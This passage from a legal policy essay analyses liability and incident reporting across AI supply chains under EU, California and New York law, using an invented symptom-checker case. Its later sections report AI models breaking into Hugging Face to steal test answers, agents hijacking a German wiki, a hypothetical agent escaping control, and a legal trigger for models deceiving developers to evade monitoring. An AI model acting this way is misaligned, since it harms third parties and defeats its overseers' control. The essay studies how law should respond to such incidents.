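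The coders agreed more about providers than about deployers. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. This is a little surprising, since the deployer is the company closest to the victim. One reason may be that who counts as the deployer depends on how somebody used the system, and news reports are often vague about that.

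Allmendinger and colleagues don't give an identification rate for each role, but some of their figures indicate how often the organisations involved go unidentified. In 1,706 (45%) of 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse, no organisation is named as the system's provider or deployer. Counting upstream providers as well added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. Companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves.

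The figure of 53 could mean that components such as base models seldom cause harm, or that journalists seldom find out which component a system contained. In 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The record names Amazon as the deployer, but not the company that made the machine. If reports can't identify the maker of a machine whose label people can read, they will probably miss many base models too. The figure also covers only upstream companies that file with the US regulator, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and all hobbyists.

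### Making each company prove its own share

If the patient can't find out who caused the fault, the law could require the companies to work that out. Hilbert's proposal, borrowed from the law on polluted land, would make each company prove that it owes less. The EU's disclosure orders and presumptions help a patient prove a claim, but Hilbert's rule would also settle how responsibility is divided among the companies when nobody can prove who caused the fault.

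American judges have shifted the burden this way before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not tell whose pellet it was, so the Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove it was not his. Both hunters had been careless, though, but B may have done nothing wrong.

Pollution cases also show how a party's share of responsibility can be proved. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railway companies had leased out part of a contaminated site. The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19%) by the share of the site's operating time covered by the lease (45%) and by the share of the pollution that came from chemicals spilled on their land (66%). The result was about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted that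 figure.

AI has no unit like the square metre for dividing responsibility. Computation is easy to count, but dividing blame by it would put more than 99% on A even if B's data had caused the fault. The companies would have to compare versions of the model instead.

The main attraction of this rule is that it would give every company a reason to keep its test results and old versions before any accident, because a company that had deleted them couldn't defend itself and would have to pay damages. The rule is hardest on people like C, who may have no records and no money for an expert. It also can't make A prove anything if A ignores the French court. I would apply it only to companies that supply models as a business, as the product liability directive does, and only after the patient has shown that the finished product was defective.

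Hilbert also points to funds that accept some uncertainty about causes. The American fund for people harmed by radiation pays once exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. The vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't concede that the vaccine was to blame. Such funds compensate people well, but if they never identify the cause, no particular company has a reason to correct it.

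### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

A rule can also be judged by how much harm it prevents, even if courts can't trace every fault. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made this approach standard in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). For Shavell, a rule should minimize the sum of what companies spend on precautions and the harm that can still be expected.

Suppose a harm would cost 100 and has a 10% chance of happening. The base model maker can test its training data more thoroughly, and the deployer can add a filter. Each precaution costs 2.

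| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maker only | 6% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Deployer only | 5% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Both | 2% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both companies should take care, because that gives the lowest total. But if the law makes each of them pay half of any loss, the maker won't. Once the deployer has added its filter, the expected harm is 5 and the maker's half is 2.5. Taking care would cut that half to 1, so the maker would spend 2 to save 1.5. So it does nothing, and the total stays at 7.

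In this example, no division of damages fixed in advance gives both companies enough reason to take care. When the deployer is already careful, the maker's precaution reduces the expected harm by 3, so the maker must bear at least two thirds of the loss for spending 2 on it to be worthwhile. When the maker is already careful, the deployer's precaution reduces the expected harm by 4, so the deployer must bear at least half. Those shares add up to more than the whole loss.

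A required standard of care can give both companies a reason to take precautions. Suppose a company that skips its precaution has to pay the entire loss if the other company was careful, while two careful companies (or two careless ones) pay half each. If the deployer is careful, a careless maker now expects to pay 5, while a careful one spends 2 on its precaution and expects to pay 1 in losses, for a total of 3. The maker therefore takes care. The deployer does too, because if the maker is careful, the deployer expects to pay 6 without its precaution and 3 with it. The combined cost of precautions and expected losses falls to 6.

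A contract can achieve the same result. Starting from equal shares, the deployer gains 1.5 if the maker takes care, because its half of the expected harm falls from 2.5 to 1. The maker loses only 0.5. If the deployer pays the maker 1 to take the precaution, both end up 0.5 better off. This works only if the two are in contact and the deployer can check that the maker took the precaution. D and A have no contract, so the symptom checker case would need the legal standard.

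| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The maker pays for all harm | Maker | 8 |
| The deployer pays for all harm | Deployer | 7 |
| Each pays half | Deployer | 7 |
| A careless company pays everything if the other was careful | Both | 6 |
| Each pays half, and the deployer pays the maker 1 for taking care | Both | 6 |

The result also depends on how many products use the model. If two deployers each built such a product and one precaution by the maker protected both, the maker would save 3 by spending 2, so equal shares would give it enough reason to take the precaution. Shared liability may therefore work well for a popular model if courts can reach its maker, but less well for a fine-tune with a single commercial user.

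The EU's product liability directive doesn't contain this kind of standard. But when D seeks recourse under national law, a court could put the whole loss on a company that skipped an obvious test.

### How accurate tracing has to be

A standard of care works only if courts can tell who met it, but they don't have to be right every time. Let *p* be the chance that a court catches a maker that skipped its precaution, and *q* the chance that it wrongly blames a careful one. If the court misses the carelessness, each company pays half. Assume the deployer is careful and the court always recognises this. The maker then takes care if

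2.5 + 2.5*p* > 3 + *q*, which means *p* > 0.2 + 0.4*q*

To deter carelessness, courts need to catch 20% of careless makers if they never blame a careful one, and 30% if they wrongly blame a careful maker a quarter of the time. Rough tracing can therefore prevent a good deal of harm, though a company could still have to pay €100,000 for someone else's mistake.

The court also has an easier question to answer here, because it has to establish whether A tested its model for wrong doses, which A's records can show, rather than which weights produced the answer. That is a good reason to base rules on precautions when the cause of a fault is too hard to find.

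### Games between makers and specialists

A fine-tuner's work builds on the maker's, but Shavell's approach treats each company's care as a separate choice. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this dependence as a game in which a generalist brings a technology up to some level of performance and a specialist then improves it for a particular field. Each pays for its own work, and they agree beforehand how to share the revenue. For a wide range of costs and revenues, some agreements lead both to contribute, even if one has much higher costs. With many specialists, some contribute, some use the technology without improving it, and others stay out.

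In a hypothetical case, two companies share a product's revenue equally. Each point of quality brings in €1 million, and improving the product by *d* points costs a company €(*d*²/100) million. Each company stops at 25 points because another point would cost it more than the €500,000 it would receive. The product reaches 50 points, and each company makes a profit of €18.75 million. If each had contributed 50 points, the product would have reached 100 and each would have made €25 million. As with shared liability, each company does too little because half of the benefit of its work goes to the other.

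In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the same researchers add a regulator, which sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both, with strict penalties. The companies then take turns investing in the technology's performance and safety. The researchers find that a weak standard applied only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard at all.

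The invented case shows how this can happen if its points now measure safety. Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points, fewer than the 50 it would have had without the law. The generalist can now contribute nothing, because the specialist must then reach 40 alone. The generalist receives €20 million while spending nothing, which is more than the €18.75 million it would have made without the law. The specialist spends €16 million and keeps €4 million, so it stays in business, but safety has fallen from 50 points to 40.

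A strong standard for both companies has the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 50 points and the finished product 100, each company earns €25 million, more than it would without regulation. Laufer and colleagues' regulation paper concludes more generally that well-placed rules let each company rely on the other to do its part.

This weakens the case for regulating only the company that deploys a system, at least if the rules are weak. But the invented example assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. Patients can't easily tell a symptom checker with 50 points from one with 40, and a maker like A, which gives its weights away, has no revenue to share. The papers are also theoretical, so they show that weak rules could backfire, not that any existing rule has.

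### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers could test how well investigators can trace faults by planting some. They might build 400 small chains like the symptom checker's, each with one fault, split equally among the base training, the fine-tuning, the merge and the deployer's instructions. Investigators who didn't know where the faults were would try to identify the faulty step in each chain. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers should count missed faults and false accusations separately, and repeat the test with some of the records removed. If investigators were right 80% of the time with those records but did little better than guessing without them, a legal duty to keep them would be well worth its cost.

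The numbers in the prevention table would also have to come from an experiment, which would run the same product with neither precaution, with only the maker's, with only the deployer's, and with both, and record the errors and costs. The most important number is the chance of harm with both. If it were 4% instead of 2%, the total would be 8 instead of 6, and only the deployer should take precautions. In this example, the maker's precaution is worth its cost only if the two together bring the chance of harm below 3%.

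Researchers could resolve the doubt about upstream providers by drawing 200 incidents at random from the incident databases and asking the companies involved which base model, fine-tunes and merges their product contained. If most companies could answer, journalists are probably missing information that a court could obtain. But if most didn't know, a court could not get that information by ordering the deployer to disclose it.

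## Where nobody answers and where several answer for the same harm

Small changes to the symptom checker case can leave nobody with a duty to prevent the harm or make several companies liable for it. In each of the five versions below, a wrong dose costs the French patient €100,000. D launches the app in 2029, when the rules for high-risk systems apply and France has adopted the product liability directive. A and B supply models as a business, and C is a hobbyist.

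### Five versions of the case

D always has a duty to test the finished app, so the "duty" column shows whether anyone within reach of the authorities had to check the particular step that went wrong. "Neither" means there is no gap or double coverage, because exactly one reachable party has the duty or the liability.

| What went wrong | Who has regulatory duties | Who is liable to the patient | Who is within reach | Duty | Compensation |
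|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's open base model had a fault nobody downstream could see | A for the model, D for the app | D, A and probably B | D, and A through its EU representative | Partial gap | Double coverage |
| C's free merge created the fault | A for its own model, D for the app | D | D | Gap | Neither |
| B's small fine-tune weakened a safeguard | A for its own model, D for the app | D and B | D, and B with difficulty | Gap | Double coverage in law, often only D in practice |
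| D used A's API for medicine although A forbids it | A for the model, D for the app | D, and A only if its model was defective | D, and A through its representative | Neither | Usually neither |
| D used A's model although A's licence excludes the EU | D for both the model and the app | D | D | Gap in practice | Neither |

Suppose A's training documents confused two drugs with similar names, and the error shows up in one answer in 50,000. D would have to check about 150,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A must reduce systemic risks, but this error is probably too small to count as one. A must also tell downstream companies about its model's limitations, but it can't describe a fault it hasn't found. No company clearly had a duty to search the training data for the error. The patient is still well protected, because D is liable for the whole app and A for its defective model.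 D can't argue that the fault was undiscoverable if A could have found it in its training data. B published a model with the same fault, and its best defence is that its training left the faulty part unchanged.

The patient depends much more on D for compensation if C's merge caused the fault. C is probably not a provider under the AI Act, so didn't have to test the merged model before posting it. A's and B's models were sound, and the directive doesn't cover free software from a hobbyist, so the patient can use it only against D. The patient could try to sue C for carelessness under ordinary French law, but would have to prove the carelessness and then collect from a private person in Brazil. If D is bankrupt, the patient will probably get nothing.

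In the version with the weakened safeguard, A's model refuses to recommend doses for children, and B's medical training makes it less likely to refuse. B's training run was too small to oblige it to compare refusals before and after training, and the European Commission would hardly consider a few lost refusals a significant change. A had tested its safeguard, and it worked. B and D are both liable, but A probably isn't unless a court decides that a safeguard this easy to weaken was itself a defect. B has no representative in the EU, so if D can't pay, the patient may have to enforce a judgment in the United States.

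When D ignores A's ban on medical use, D made the decision that went wrong and had the duty to check whether the model was suitable. The ban may also mean D has no right to A's help under Article 25. A keeps its own duties for the model but may know nothing about the app. Schnurr notes that a provider with many API customers may find it difficult or even impossible to monitor them all. The patient never agreed to A's terms, so the ban doesn't protect A if its model was defective. But the ban supports A's argument that the model was safe enough for the uses A allowed and that D's design caused the harm. That argument would be weaker if A had noticed thousands of medical questions from D's account and done nothing.

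If A's licence clearly excludes the EU, D also has the provider's duties for A's model, which it can't realistically meet. A BMW representative raised a similar problem in an interview with Hacker and colleagues. Only the original provider can fulfil some duties, such as those on copyright and cybersecurity, so it is unclear who takes them on when a fine-tuner becomes the provider. The patient can rely only on D, because A can deny having placed its model on the EU market.

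### Duties without compensation, and compensation without duties

The patient receives €100,000 in all five versions as long as D can pay. The gaps are further up the chain, where B and C have no duty to check the model after changing it.

A job applicant whom CV-ranking software wrongly rejects may get no compensation from anyone. From December 2027 an authority can fine the software's provider for failing to manage such risks, but the fine would go to the state, and the directive doesn't cover the applicant's purely financial loss.

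The American reporting laws also impose duties without giving victims a claim. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives injured people no right to sue over a violation, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. It also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a victim can't use that law to get one as evidence.

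### Reporting one incident to three authorities

A company that offers an advanced model in the EU, California and New York may have to report the same incident in all three places. The EU has two separate reporting duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. One applies to providers of high-risk systems, with deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The other applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days.

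The EU's voluntary code of practice gives model makers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

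| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days for the incidents above under the code |
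| California | The developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| New York | The developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |

The California Legislature and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of these events:

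- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, leads to actual harm.
- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

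Suppose a developer learns on Monday, 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has escaped its control and seriously injured a warehouse worker. The developer has signed the EU code, and its frontier model is on the market in New York, California and the EU. The developer must report to New York by Thursday, 4 March, and to California and the EU by 16 March. If the agent is still a danger to others, both state laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

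The deadlines also start at different moments. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that spends two weeks confirming an incident could therefore miss New York's deadline and still argue that it had just discovered the incident under California's rule. For high-risk systems in the EU, the 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a long investigation into its cause doesn't extend them. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

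New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such express limit and may apply to companies elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The symptom checker involves less duplicate reporting than the table suggests. Providers of medical devices report under Article 73 only if an incident breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. D would instead report the patient's injury under EU medical device law, which also has a general limit of 15 days. A might also have to report it if it learned that its model had contributed to serious harm. Neither American state would receive a report, because A's model is below the computing threshold that both use.

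### Incidents that all the laws may miss

When several laws define a reportable incident in the same way, an incident can fall outside all of them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may not have had to report this under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all use the same definition.

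Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that didn't occur. The fourth is deception of the developer, and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task. The test must also not have been designed to provoke the behavior. That condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to show would be that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They add that a government often needs the report to judge such questions, so it makes little sense to require the answers first.

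I find this criticism convincing. If New York copied California's definition to make compliance easier, it succeeded, but a developer with no duty to report in one state will usually have none in the other. A second law would add more protection if it covered escapes from a test environment even when nobody was hurt.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the AI Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

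The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, which describes a planned trial and hardly fits an escape. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model used only inside a company can also count as on the market if the company needs it to provide a service or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A hacking test on an unreleased model would not obviously meet either condition.

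The Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and the Commission may have to settle it there. OpenAI has also filed an EU report about its agents hijacking a German wiki. TNW notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil, since nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

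### One company in three roles

A single company can also face several sets of rules. If A builds the symptom checker itself and sells it in France, it is the provider of a model with systemic risk, the provider of a high-risk system and the manufacturer of a product. The Commission's guidelines confirm that a company that puts its own model into its own system has the duties for both.

A's three roles don't give the patient an extra source of money. A must pay the €100,000 only once, and if it goes bankrupt, the patient can't claim from another company in the chain. But the arrangement removes disputes between companies, and there is no other company that could refuse to help or claim to know nothing. A has the training data, the test results and the app's instructions, so the patient can ask the court to order A to disclose all of them.

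A can reuse much of its work. One set of medical questions could provide results for the model's documentation, the app's accuracy test and A's defence in court. But A can't use the same analysis for everything, because a model may pass a test for hacking skills and still recommend the wrong dose.

Reporting can also be simpler for such a company. If A sold a recruiting tool based on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise both the tool and the model, so A could report an incident involving both to that office. Latham & Watkins recommends that companies with both reporting duties align their procedures. The symptom checker could still involve two authorities, because it is also a medical device.

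### When a second defendant helps

A second liable company helps victims most when one fault injures many of them, because their claims may bankrupt the company they sue first. Suppose 500 patients each lose €100,000, €50 million in total, and D has €10 million, including its insurance. If A's model was defective and A has €30 million of insurance, the two companies can pay €40 million between them.

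| Cause of the harm | Money available | Each patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| A's model was defective | €40 million | €80,000 |
| C's merge caused the fault | €10 million | €20,000 |

The patients receive four times as much for the same injuries when A is liable, provided A has money they can collect. Making B liable too wouldn't help them much if B were one person with little money.

The extra protection requires both insurers to be ready to pay up to their limits, although the patients can collect their losses only once. The companies may also spend years arguing about their shares. These drawbacks seem acceptable for serious injuries, especially since nobody else has to pay if D can cover the claims.

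Two companies with a duty to test can also prevent more harm than one. If A and D each have an 80% chance of finding a fault, and their tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. But if D repeats A's questions on a model with the same fault, it will miss what A missed, and the chance stays at 20%. D should therefore test what A can't, such as the way worried patients describe their symptoms.

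### When companies do the same work twice

The best evidence of wasted effort comes from 15 interviews that Hacker and colleagues conducted with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. They also held a workshop. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps with German rules on risk management in banks. A compliance manager at Tiplu, which makes medical software, said the AI Act spells out much of what medical device law already implies. The manager wanted the existing inspectors to add the AI Act's requirements to their checklist so that Tiplu could avoid a separate assessment.

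Another medical technology company, Zana Technologies, pointed out that a second review also takes up the inspectors' time. There are already too few inspectors, so duplicated reviews could delay other companies' products.

These complaints deserve attention, but they don't measure the cost. Companies have an interest in describing rules as burdensome, and the German AI Association supported the study. The 90% is one bank's estimate of how many requirements overlap, not a share of its spending. The AI Act already removes some of the duplication. A bank that follows its own sector's governance rules meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and medical device makers can include the AI checks in their existing assessment. Tiplu's proposal is therefore close to the law's purpose, provided that the inspectors are qualified to do both kinds of check.

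In its 2021 impact assessment for the draft AI Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. If 90% of that work repeated an existing assessment, the waste would be at most about €13,000 per system. Nobody had experience with the rules in 2021, so actual costs could be much higher, particularly for a start-up that has to hire its first compliance officer.

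Duplicate incident reports probably waste less effort. California and New York require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that has written a report for one state can adapt it for the other in minutes. Working out which laws apply and when each deadline starts takes more effort. A representative of the software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law will often require reports about the same incident.

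Lawmakers have begun to reduce this overlap. New York can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and developers then only have to send the state a copy. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that one event may trigger reports under several EU laws, but the AI Act limits the repetition. For example, if another EU law already requires an equivalent report about certain high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

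New York's option doesn't extend to EU reports. The state could accept a copy of an EU report if it arrived within 72 hours and contained the same four facts. This would save developers some work without giving New York less information, but it would do nothing about incidents that neither law covers.
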